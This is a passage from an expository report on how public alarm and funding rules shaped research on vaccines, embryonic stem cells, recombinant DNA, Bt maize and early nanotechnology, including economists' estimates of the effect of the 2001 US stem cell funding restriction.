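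Between 1978 and 1981, people filed nine such lawsuits against the manufacturers. By the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third, Lederle, estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, supplies ran short. Ordinary liability had come close to taking a vaccine that protected children from a sometimes fatal disease off the market, though nobody had voted to ban it.

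Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act. Since 1988 injured people have had to apply to a federal compensation programme before they can sue a manufacturer. They need not show that anyone was at fault. If they suffered a listed injury within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. A tax on each dose pays for the awards. By 2025 the programme had paid out more than $5 billion, though the government had settled many cases without accepting that the vaccine had caused the injury.

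The Act also required doctors to report certain injuries. In 1990 the government set up the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which accepts reports from anyone. A report does not prove that a vaccine caused an illness, but an unusual cluster can prompt a study. By July 1999 the system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in babies given RotaShield, a new vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Officials recommended suspending its use, further studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Companies tested the next two rotavirus vaccines in trials of more than 60,000 babies each, enough to look for such a rare side effect.

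Congress also ordered an independent review of the whooping cough vaccine. In 1991 the Institute of Medicine found evidence consistent with the vaccine causing rare, acute brain illness, but too little to say whether it caused permanent damage. In 1995 the government responded to this research by narrowing its list of injuries presumed to be caused by vaccines, which made many claims harder to win and angered some parents.

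Safety research produced a purified "acellular" whooping cough vaccine that causes less fever and pain. Japanese scientists had developed it after a vaccine scare at home, and US agencies helped fund large trials in Europe. American regulators approved it for older children in 1991 and for babies in 1996. The Act probably helped by keeping manufacturers in the market and making safer vaccines an official goal, but the work had begun before it passed. The new vaccine's protection fades faster, which contributed to later outbreaks. In 2012 the United States recorded more than 48,000 cases of whooping cough, the most since 1955.

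The levy did not pay for this research, because the fund can spend money only on compensation and running costs. Safety studies therefore depend on ordinary government budgets and officials' continued interest. The Act set up a task force on safer childhood vaccines, which disbanded in 1998. In 2018 the health department said it could find none of the progress reports that the Act required every two years. Under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, the department revived the task force in August 2025 after a lawsuit backed by a campaign group he had once led.

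Critics also argue that the law weakened manufacturers' reasons to improve their products. The tax at first depended on a vaccine's risk. It was $4.56 a dose for the whooping cough combination and 29 cents for polio vaccine. In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, so a safer vaccine no longer earned a lower tax. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* that families could not sue over a vaccine's design even if a safer design had been possible. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that this left nobody to make sure manufacturers kept up with scientific advances. The majority answered that Congress had made federal agencies, not juries, responsible for improving vaccines.

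## Stem cells: limits on public money and what they did to research

During the dispute over embryonic stem cells, the US government refused to fund some of the research but left all of it legal, so scientists with private or state money could continue.

The objection was mainly moral, so the case is less useful for judging safety research than for learning how much a funding limit slows a field and whether it leads scientists to look for a substitute.

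### Federal money before 2001

From 1973 the federal government refused to fund research on human embryos and fetuses. President Jimmy Carter set up an Ethics Advisory Board in 1978 to oversee embryo research. According to *International Stem Cell Collaboration*, a comparison of American and British policy, the board never approved a project and never met after Ronald Reagan's election. In 1993 Congress passed a law that would have let the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, fund such work. President Bill Clinton accepted part of this but refused to pay for creating embryos solely for experiments.

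In 1996 Congress reversed course and banned federal money for research that harms embryos. Lawmakers have attached this ban, the Dickey–Wicker Amendment, to the NIH's budget every year since. So when James Thomson first grew human embryonic stem cells in 1998, he relied on money from Geron, a biotechnology company.

After Thomson's success, the NIH was unsure whether it could fund research on cells that someone else had extracted. A government lawyer, Harriet Rabb, advised in 1999 that it could, because the cells were not embryos. In August 2000 the NIH invited proposals, which it planned to review the following March. The new Bush administration put the proposals on hold (Furman, Murray and Stern, *Growing Stem Cells*, 2012).

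### Bush's rule of August 2001

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal grants could pay for research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but not for making new lines or studying any made later. He said that for the existing lines "the life and death decision has already been made", and that paying for work on them would not encourage anyone to destroy more embryos.

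The rule did not limit private, state or local funding. The NIH under Clinton had invited proposals but made no grants, so the rule also opened the first clear route to federal funding for this research. Opponents of embryo research objected that the government would now pay for work that depended on destroying embryos, and scientists said the limits would delay treatments.

Only 21 of the existing lines became available to federally funded scientists. Most of the early lines had picked up material from the mouse cells used to grow them, which made them poorly suited to treating patients. The rule had a moral purpose, but it also kept federal money away from newer lines that might have been safer.

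Scientists studying newer lines had to keep that work physically and organisationally apart from anything federal grants supported. *Universities Segregate Stem Cell Research*, by Brickley, described universities separating the two kinds of work as private and state money arrived. Some laboratories colour-coded their instruments and workspace to show who had paid for what. Johnston called this practice somewhat absurd in *America's Stem Cell Mess* and pointed out that each new funder also brought its own rules and reporting requirements.

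### State bans and state money

Some states did outlaw or restrict the research, though few of them had much of it under way. Louisiana banned any use or destruction of embryos for research and recognised an embryo as a legal person. South Dakota, Kansas and Nebraska also passed restrictive laws.

Other states offered money. In November 2004 California's voters passed Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research. Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin also approved funding for research or buildings. New Jersey was the first state to fund projects, in December 2005, and by 2007 scientists had received only a limited part of what the states had approved. Even so, states provided $250 million for embryonic stem cell research in 2007, according to Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic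 Stem Cell Research in the United States*. The NIH spent $88 million on it in 2008.

Private donors contributed too. Harvard University founded a stem cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 donors had given it about $50 million. Furman and his co-authors estimated that private funding of embryonic stem cell research roughly matched public funding in the years after the rule, though they had no precise figures.

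### Repeal in 2009 and new limits in 2026

President Barack Obama removed the cut-off date in March 2009, and the NIH approved the first additional lines that December. The Dickey–Wicker Amendment stayed in force, so researchers still needed non-federal money to extract the cells. A lawsuit then briefly stopped federal funding in 2010, so the uncertainty continued.

The second Trump administration began tightening the rules again in January 2026, starting with a related material, tissue from aborted fetuses. The first Trump administration had ended work on fetal tissue in the NIH's own laboratories and required outside applicants to explain why no other material would do, as Yeager reported in *NIH Announces Details of Human Fetal Tissue Research Restrictions*. The Biden administration lifted those limits. The new policy goes further and stops all NIH funding for research on tissue from elective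 abortions, according to Ropes & Gray's *NIH Prohibits Use of Federal Funds for Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue* (2026). Only 77 NIH projects used fetal tissue in 2024, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported, and scientists may still use cell lines grown from it years ago.

The next day the NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines for the list that grant-holders may use. In its notice, NIH (2026) said scientists could keep using the 503 lines already on the list, and asked for comments on where other kinds of cell could replace embryonic ones. The agency presented the pause as a scientific matter, pointing out that it had last approved a new line in December 2023 and that its spending on embryonic cells had levelled off since 2019.

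Many who wrote in support had other reasons. The National Catholic Bioethics Center (2026) and three other Catholic organisations based their reply on defending human dignity. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), which represents nearly 5,000 people, urged the NIH to keep investing in embryonic cells, and a federation of biology societies asked it to lift the pause, as Randolph reported in *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility* (2026).

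### Licensing in Britain

Britain dealt with the same moral dispute by licensing the research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 lets scientists study an embryo for up to 14 days after fertilisation if they have a licence from a public regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Embryo research without a licence is a crime. At first the law allowed licences mainly for research on infertility, miscarriage and inherited disease. In 2001 Parliament added research into serious disease, which covered most work on stem cells.

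Privately funded scientists faced tighter regulation in Britain than in most American states, where the work needed no federal licence. But British scientists with a licence could use public money, and did not have to worry that the next government would change the funding rules. *Globalization of Stem Cell Science*, a study of research networks, calls the British approach permissive but highly regulated and describes American policy as constantly in flux.

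Licensing did not meet the objections of people who believe that an embryo has full human rights from conception, but it offered everyone else a fixed limit and an inspector to enforce it. Germany instead banned production of the cells, but let scientists import foreign lines created before a cut-off date, originally 1 January 2002 and later 1 May 2007.

### How economists measured the effect

American research on embryonic stem cells grew after 2001, but the field was new and growing everywhere. To judge the rule's effect, economists need to estimate how fast American research would have grown without it. They often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a field affected by a policy with the change over the same years in a similar, unaffected field.

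Suppose that before a rule, American laboratories published 100 papers for every 100 published abroad, both on stem cells and in the comparison field. Afterwards they publish 45 for every 100 on stem cells and 90 for every 100 in the comparison field. The smaller fall in the comparison field suggests that the stem cell figure would have slipped to 90 anyway, as science grew in other countries. The estimated effect of the rule is therefore a fall from 90 to 45, a loss of half. A simple before-and-after comparison would instead attribute the whole fall from 100 to 45 to the rule. The estimate is reliable only if the two fields would otherwise have developed alike.

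Furman and his co-authors compared embryonic stem cells with RNA interference (RNAi), a natural process that switches off individual genes and that biologists use to find out what genes do. Both fields took off after breakthroughs by American scientists in 1998, but RNAi caused no political dispute, and laboratories could not easily switch from one to the other. They decided against using other kinds of stem cell as their main comparison because scientists who could not get funding for embryonic cells would probably turn to those, so the rule itself would increase research on them.

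The economists began with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from a June 2001 NIH report, and 51 on RNAi, taken from a list by a company that sold RNAi products. As a measure of the research that others built on these discoveries, they counted the new papers citing them each year from 1996 to 2007, separating papers whose corresponding author worked in the United States from the rest. They adjusted for each original paper's popularity and age and for the calendar year.

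### How far American research fell behind

Furman and colleagues concluded that American output after the rule was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. Their yearly estimates show that the gap was widest at first:

| Year | American follow-on research, % of the level expected from RNAi |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 89 |
| 2001 | 49 |
| 2002 | 43 |
| 2003 | 40 |
| 2004 | 67 |
| 2005 | 74 |
| 2006 | 66 |
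| 2007 | 79 |

By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Measured against papers from the same issues of the same journals, American research fell short by 46 per cent in 2002–2003 and 22 per cent in 2004–2007. Measured against research on other stem cells, the gap was 36 per cent in the first period and gone in the second, which fits the researchers' suspicion that the rule had affected both fields.

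Scientists at the 25 leading American research universities drove much of the recovery. Their output almost fully recovered after 2003, while output at other American institutions recovered only partly. Leading universities could raise private money more easily and pay for separate laboratories. Papers that American scientists wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001, and papers by purely American teams suffered more. State grants probably did not start the recovery, since hardly any had reached laboratories by 2004.

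Furman and colleagues estimate that six months to a year pass between starting a project and publishing it, so a rule announced in August 2001 can hardly explain a sharp drop in publications that same year. They attribute the drop to uncertainty after the presidential election, and accept that this uncertainty may have discouraged scientists more than the rule did. They compare the rule with the funding scientists had hoped for, because there were no existing federal grants to take away.

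Citations are also an indirect measure. If scientists had avoided citing the original papers to escape funders' attention, the estimate would exaggerate the loss. Papers that opened a completely new line of research might not have cited the originals.

### Why other researchers found no overall loss

Three years later, Vakili and colleagues concluded that the 2001 rule had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They compared each country's share of 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells with its share of 64,047 papers on other stem cells and 13,813 on RNAi. They grouped other countries by whether their policies were flexible or restrictive, and treated the United States separately.

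| Share of papers, about 1999–2010 | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNAi |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| All countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| All countries with constrained policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| United Kingdom | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Germany | 4% | 8% | 7% |

American scientists' share of papers on embryonic stem cells was about the same as their share in the other two fields. For countries with constrained policies, the share of embryonic papers was less than half their share in the other two fields. This suggests that legal bans and strict national rules held research back much more than the American limit on one source of money. The classification of countries is debatable, however. Vakili and colleagues list Japan as constrained, while *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*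 (Moon and Cho, 2014) counts it as permissive.

These shares combine a dozen years, so a bad start may not show in the total. Scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, and the dozen years include nearly two after Obama's repeal. Vakili and colleagues themselves describe a brief American lag in the early 2000s.

They also found that research had moved. From about 2007, publications in states that funded it early pulled away from those in states that never did. Nearly 30 per cent of American papers on embryonic cells had a foreign co-author, and American scientists chose partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times for other stem cells and RNAi. Vakili and colleagues credited a joint paper to every country involved, so some of the American resilience in their count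 came from work done with partners abroad.

Moon and Cho explain part of the disagreement by separating research on deriving new lines from research on how the cells develop into other tissues. The rule barred federal money for the first but allowed it for the second if scientists used approved lines. Between 1998–2001 and 2002–2005 the American share of papers on derivation fell from 25 to 13.9 per cent, while its share of those on how the cells develop rose from 25 to 31.6 per cent. Derivation made up less than a tenth of all the papers, so even a steep fall there barely affected the total.

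The early figures come from very few papers. The published percentages are consistent with as few as two American papers out of eight in the first period and five out of 36 in the second. Moon and Cho judged the shortfall in the second period statistically significant, but a change of one or two papers in the first period would greatly alter the size of the fall.

Applying the difference-in-differences method to their totals reverses the result, probably because almost nobody was yet publishing on embryonic stem cells in 1998–2001, which makes those years a poor baseline. The American share of all embryonic stem cell papers rose by about 7 percentage points between the two periods, while the American share of RNAi papers fell by about 8. That would suggest a gain of about 15 points under the rule.

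Researchers had also defined the field differently. Moon and Cho describe an earlier dispute in which Aaron Levine, a public policy researcher, found that the United States was underperforming, while Löser and colleagues found that it had kept its position. Löser's group pointed out that American research seems to decline in a count of papers citing Thomson's 1998 discovery, but not in a count of papers in which scientists derived or used the cells.

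The studies disagree about the total effect, but they agree that American research fell behind for the first few years, that the loss was greatest where the rule applied directly, and that scientists got around the rule through other funders and foreign partners. None of them gives much support to the claim that the rule permanently crippled American research.

### Scientists' choices and commercial treatments

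Counts of papers do not include people who left the field or never entered it. Levine attributed the American shortfall to some scientists moving to companies, where they had less reason to publish. He and others also found researchers moving to states and countries with better funding prospects. In a later survey of several hundred American stem cell scientists, Levine found that repeated policy changes had hurt many of them, including some who worked only with uncontroversial cells. The survey could not count scientists who had left the field, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

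Companies may have reacted too. Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, followed cell therapies, which put living cells into patients. In 2002 American companies began developing 26 and foreign companies five. In 2005 American companies began ten and foreign companies 24, but by 2006 American companies led again. Huang and Jong also found that American projects from 2001–2003 were more likely to fail than foreign ones. Their final study, *Public Funding for Science* (2019), covered 570 projects and again found fewer American starts and more abandoned projects, with a recovery once the outlook for public funding improved.

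Jong argues in Leiden University's *How public money for science leads to new medicines* (2019) that companies prefer fields where they expect steady public funding. Public money draws in investors, equipment makers and partners for clinical trials, and they all hesitate when that funding looks uncertain.

The 2014 figures support this less firmly when one groups the years:

| Project began | US projects per year | Foreign projects per year | US failure rate | Foreign failure rate |
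|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 10 | 5 | 76% | 79% |
| 2001–2003 | 17 | 9 | 92% | 85% |
| 2004–2008 | 21 | 21 | 67% | 75% |
| 2009–2011 | 17 | 26 | 27% | 24% |

American companies started more projects a year after the rule than before it. Their share of all new projects fell from 68 per cent in 1997–2000 to 40 per cent in 2009–2011, but growth abroad probably explains much of the change, since the lowest share came after Obama's repeal. In 2001–2003, 48 of 52 American projects failed, only about four more than would have failed at the foreign rate. Failure rates were low in the last period partly because those projects had had little time to fail.

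Many of these therapies also used the patient's own cells, which the rule did not restrict. Huang and Jong take this as a sign that the damage spread beyond embryonic research. It could equally mean that something else troubled American biotechnology companies in those years, and the study's comparison with foreign companies cannot rule that out.

### What the NIH spent on other stem cells

Sanberg, in *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, described it as conventional wisdom that Bush's rule had greatly reduced funding for stem cell research. Federal spending in fact grew, including spending on embryonic cells:

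| Year | All NIH stem cell research | Human embryonic stem cells | Embryonic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | about $550 million | about $24 million | 4% |
| 2008 | $938 million | $88 million | 9% |
| 2012 | $1.4 billion | $146 million | 10% |

Most of the money went to adult and animal cells throughout, even three years after the repeal, so it is hard to say that the rule had redirected it there. Some of it paid for work on blood disorders and other subjects that scientists would have studied anyway, and the whole NIH budget roughly doubled between 1995 and 2005. The clearest redirection was in what individual scientists chose to study, since many laboratories worked with several kinds of stem cell and could shift between them.

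The government later gave more direct support to substitutes for embryonic stem cells. In 2005 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised Bush, published *Alternative Sources of Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, a review of four ways to obtain similar cells without destroying a healthy embryo. One was to turn adult cells back into an embryo-like state. In July 2006 the Senate voted unanimously for a bill to support such methods, but the House did not pass it. That month Bush vetoed a bill that would have widened funding for embryonic cells. When he vetoed a similar bill in June 2007, he also ordered the health department to support research on alternatives.

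### Induced pluripotent stem cells

By then Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University had already made the main discovery, reporting in August 2006 that they had turned mouse skin cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells. They started with 24 genes that seemed important in embryonic stem cells, inserted them into the skin cells, and then left genes out until they found that four were enough. They called the results induced pluripotent stem cells, "pluripotent" meaning able to become any tissue of the body. In November 2007 Yamanaka's group and Thomson's group in Wisconsin both reported doing the same with human cells, Thomson's with a partly different set of genes.

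Induced cells came closer than any earlier substitute to meeting the moral objection, because scientists could make them from a patient's skin without an embryo. Supporters of Bush quickly credited him, and the columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote in the *Washington Post* that the discovery had vindicated him. Thomson and Alan Leshner, the head of a large American scientific society, replied in the same newspaper that both teams had depended entirely on earlier embryonic stem cell research and had succeeded despite the restrictions.

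A Kyoto laboratory made the first induced pluripotent stem cells, from mouse cells, with Japanese public funding rather than American money redirected by the restriction. Bush ordered support for alternatives ten months later. The scientific idea was not a response to the rule either. John Gurdon had shown with frogs in the 1960s that the nucleus of a specialised cell could still direct the growth of a whole animal, and Dolly the sheep had extended this to mammals. In 2001 another Kyoto group had reset adult mouse cells by fusing them with embryonic stem cells.

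It is more plausible that controversy in the United States, the largest funder of medical research, made a method without embryos more valuable to scientists everywhere. Yamanaka told the *New York Times* in 2007 that he had once looked at an embryo through a microscope in a friend's clinic, thought of his daughters and wanted to find another way. Japan also required government approval for work on human embryonic stem cells. Yamanaka's own moral concern, and perhaps Japanese regulation, therefore seem to have influenced the discovery. Nobody can know whether it would have come later without Bush's rule.

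Thomson's success in Wisconsin is better evidence for an American influence, since he worked under the rule and knew how inconvenient it was. But he had also been the first to grow human embryonic stem cells, and his group needed that experience to recognise cells that behaved like them. The rule may have made substitutes for embryonic cells more attractive while slowing the embryonic research needed to develop them.

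Once induced cells existed, the restriction probably made them more appealing to American laboratories, which could study them with federal grants and without separate equipment. Yet scientists kept moving towards them after 2009, when federal money for embryonic cells was easier to get. By 2026 the NIH was steadily increasing its support for induced cells, while its support for embryonic cells stayed flat. Low cost, easy access and the chance to use a patient's own cells were enough to attract researchers without the restriction.

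Induced stem cells, the substitute for embryonic ones, also had dangers. One of the four genes Yamanaka used to make them can cause cancer, and in 2007 his group reported tumours in about a fifth of the offspring of mice that carried the cells. To reduce the hazard, scientists then looked for ways to leave out that gene and to avoid inserting genes permanently. People who objected to embryo research on moral grounds had not asked for this work, which became necessary because scientists hoped to put the cells into patients.

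The NIH gave induced cells as one reason for its embryonic stem cell registry pause in 2026. The ISSCR replied that new limits "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", because federal money already cannot pay for deriving the cells, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*. People who think it wrong to use cells from a destroyed embryo would not accept that answer, and they could add that federal grants for studying new lines give private laboratories a reason to make those lines.

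## Cases in which alarm paid for safety research

American disputes over gene splicing in the 1970s, insect-resistant maize around 2000 and nanotechnology in the following decade arose mostly from fear of physical harm, unlike the dispute over embryonic stem cells. In all three, public agencies paid scientists to investigate.

### The scientists' halt of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. In a typical experiment, researchers take a small loop of DNA called a plasmid out of a bacterium, cut it open with an enzyme and splice in a gene from elsewhere. They then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene every time it divides. Most laboratories used *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut.

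The first alarm came in June 1971, when the biologist Robert Pollack learned that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*. Because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, Pollack worried that the altered bacteria might cause cancer in people (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*). Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

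By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made splicing DNA much easier, and other biologists began to worry. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One could make bacteria resistant to more antibiotics or able to produce toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. The same letter asked the NIH to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, according to Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that scientists everywhere seem to have complied.

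In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. On the last evening, lawyers warned them about lawsuits and government regulators, which made them more determined to agree on rules themselves, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Rogers (2023), who covered the meeting as a reporter, recalls in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI* an implicit fear that Congress would otherwise write much stricter rules. The next day all but four or five participants voted to resume most experiments, with precautions, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones.

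In June 1976, Donald Fredrickson, the director of the NIH, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar agreement. They prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment. The lowest, P1, was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, and in the highest, P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Johnson (1982) reported in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that they bound only researchers with federal money, but that most companies chose to follow them.

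### Cambridge and Congress

The NIH guidelines did not calm everyone. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while its review board studied the problem. The board's members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, and none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony before recommending the NIH rules with a few additions, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

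Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977, by Talbot's count. One proposed a total moratorium until scientists had completed a risk assessment, and another proposed licensing researchers and laboratories. Scientists lobbied against the bills, and Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* describes legislators' enthusiasm cooling over the next year. No bill reached the floor of either chamber. The existing guidelines probably made a law seem less urgent, but Congress was also too divided to agree on one.

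### Weakened bacteria and the mouse experiment

At Asilomar the biologist Sydney Brenner had promoted research to reduce the hazard by breeding bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Biologists altered K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had used for decades, so that it depended on nutrients scarce in nature and was sensitive to sunlight and bile. They had to send the NIH data on its survival before using it as a certified safer strain. Grace reports that the weakened bacteria proved hardier than their designers had believed, so they would have given less protection than expected if the danger had been real.

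Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then tested whether bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus could spread the virus. They used polyoma, which readily infects mice and can give them tumours. If gut bacteria could release working viral DNA inside an animal, mice exposed to them should become infected.

The researchers needed to know how infectious the DNA was on its own to interpret any failure to infect. Israel, Chan and colleagues, including Rowe and Martin, measured this in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979). Injected polyoma DNA infected mice, but 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficiently than the whole virus. The average infecting dose was between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, roughly a thousand times as much or more, did not become infected.

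In the main test, the team put polyoma DNA into weakened K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. No mice became infected. In a companion experiment, the researchers instead used a virus that infects bacteria to carry the DNA. Injections infected some mice when the virus carried two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end. Critics took this as evidence that splicing could create a new route of infection, though an inefficient one.

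The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists, ran its own polyoma test on lab-grown mouse cells. None of the spliced molecules was as infectious as polyoma DNA alone, and most were much less infectious.

Alarm created the demand for these experiments but also delayed them. In May 1977 opponents sued to block Rowe and Martin's study, and the government did not win the case until March 1978. The work also needed a P4 laboratory, and the first one for recombinant DNA research opened only in 1978, according to NIAID, the NIH's institute for infectious diseases. In his memoir, Fredrickson wrote that the Asilomar rules had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

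### How the NIH relaxed its rules

The NIH first eased its guidelines in December 1978, shortly before the mouse results appeared in print. It relied heavily on expert meetings. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. Virologists who met at Ascot, England, in January 1978 concluded that copying viral DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself, and usually less risky.

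Foreign competition added pressure on the NIH. French authorities had approved an experiment with viral DNA in a P3 laboratory when the American rules still required the stricter P4. John Tooze of EMBO recalled for the organization that he had told an NIH hearing that the agency's rules on viruses "were nonsense".

The NIH did not publish a plan for a full risk assessment programme until 1979, after this first relaxation. Talbot says that NIH-funded risk experiments provided some of the scientific support for changes to the rules over the years. In 1981 the agency exempted most research with K-12, which about 80 per cent of studies used, from the rules. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the remaining rules voluntary, but in 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions that received NIH money.

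LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who later served on that committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode delayed recombinant DNA research by at most two or three years.

### Who chose the questions

Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, complained that scientists at Asilomar had assessed only the experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial uses and possible misuse. The organisers had deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. In 1982 the NIH committee declined to add a ban on weapons work to the guidelines, on the grounds that a 1972 treaty already covered it.

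In *Molecular Politics*, the historian Susan Wright makes a related argument about the later meetings. She argues that scientists narrowed the question to whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, which they could answer reassuringly, and paid less attention to infections among laboratory workers and to other bacteria that might pick up the spliced genes. Cassata and de Chadarevian found archival evidence that gives her some support, showing that EMBO designed its risk experiments partly to loosen the rules.

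Scientists also had money and careers at stake. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) reported that Stanford's biochemists held NIH grants worth about $1.4 million for recombinant DNA projects. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected to the NIH regulating research it also funded, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

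These motives don't show that the conclusion about K-12 was wrong. Fredrickson says the molecular biologists who wrote the first rules lacked advice from infection experts, who knew how hard it would be to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. Consulting those experts corrected a mistake. The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of experiments did not accidentally produce a new epidemic germ. That record is good evidence about laboratory accidents, but not about how people might deliberately use the technology, which was Krimsky's concern.

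Outsiders gained some influence. In December 1978 the government expanded the NIH committee, which had begun with 14 scientists, to 25 voting members and required that at least six have knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

### Bt maize and the monarch butterfly

In May 1999, a month before European ministers announced their halt on GM approvals, John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University reported in *Nature* on an experiment in which they dusted pollen from Bt maize onto leaves of milkweed, the only plant that monarch caterpillars eat. After four days, 44 per cent of the caterpillars on those leaves had died. None had died on leaves with ordinary maize pollen or no pollen.

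The monarch is one of North America's best-loved insects, and campaigners against GM crops soon adopted it as a symbol. But the researchers had judged the amount of pollen by eye and had not measured how much caterpillars encounter outdoors. Losey himself warned against drawing conclusions about wild monarchs from the experiment alone.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates crops that produce their own insecticide, asked the companies for more data in December 1999. The Department of Agriculture and a group of biotechnology companies then jointly provided about $200,000 for field studies. To estimate the danger, university and government scientists in the United States and Canada measured how much pollen harmed a caterpillar and how much pollen caterpillars actually encountered.

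Six papers published in September 2001 examined whether Bt maize pollen harmed monarch caterpillars, which feed on milkweed. Pollen from the two main types of Bt maize caused no short-term harm below about 1,000 grains per square centimetre of leaf. Milkweed inside maize fields carried an average of 171 grains per square centimetre, and 95 per cent of leaf samples had fewer than 600. Two metres outside the field, the average was 14. A third type, Event 176, harmed caterpillars at very low doses, but farmers grew little of it and its makers were withdrawing it.

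The researchers also estimated the risk to the whole population by counting how many monarchs grew up in maize fields and how many of those were feeding while the maize shed pollen. Monarchs used the fields more than many people had expected, so the reassuring result depended mainly on the low toxicity of the pollen. They concluded that the main types had a negligible effect on monarch populations.

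The EPA's approvals for Bt maize were due to expire in 2001, so the results arrived in time for the renewal decision. In October the agency renewed the main approvals for seven years and asked for research on longer exposure, which Galen Dively and colleagues published in 2004. When caterpillars fed on leaves with Bt pollen throughout their development, about 24 per cent fewer reached adulthood. But Dively's group estimated that only 2.4 per cent of the breeding population in the main maize region would be exposed, so the extra deaths would be about 0.6 per cent of that population (0.24 × 2.4).

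Companies that stood to gain from a favourable result partly funded the 2001 studies. However, the researchers published their measurements for others to check, and the later study found a harm that the short tests had missed.

Herbicide resistance, a different GM trait, may have hurt monarchs far more than Bt pollen did. The weedkiller that farmers spray on herbicide-resistant crops also kills the milkweed growing among them. In 2012 John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser, who had both worked on the pollen studies, estimated that milkweed in the American Midwest had fallen by 58 per cent between 1999 and 2010, and the number of monarchs produced there by 81 per cent. Some ecologists attribute more of the monarch's decline to deaths during migration. The alarm of 1999 had directed money towards Bt pollen, while the loss of milkweed attracted much less attention.

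### A reserved share for risk research

The United States also has a way to fund risk assessment without waiting for a scare. Unlike the tax on vaccines, which pays for no research, a 1990 farm law required the Department of Agriculture to spend at least 1 per cent of its biotechnology research money on assessing the risks of genetically modified organisms. Congress raised the share to 2 per cent in 2002.

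Because the share is fixed, the money grows with the department's spending on biotechnology research even when the public is not worried. But the rule does not count what companies spend on developing crops, and the programme has usually had only a few million dollars a year. That is enough for several small field studies, but not for long-term monitoring across the country.

### Nanotechnology and the memory of GM crops

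Nanotechnology is work on materials with features smaller than about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Familiar substances can behave differently at that size, which makes them useful but also means that safety tests on larger particles may not apply. In January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative to coordinate federal research.

Some of the first warnings about nanotechnology concerned machines that did not exist. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that people should stop developing certain technologies, including tiny self-copying machines. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) featured swarms of such machines hunting people. The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against GM crops, pointed out that companies were already selling nanoparticles whose health effects nobody had properly studied, and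 it called for a moratorium in 2002 and 2003.

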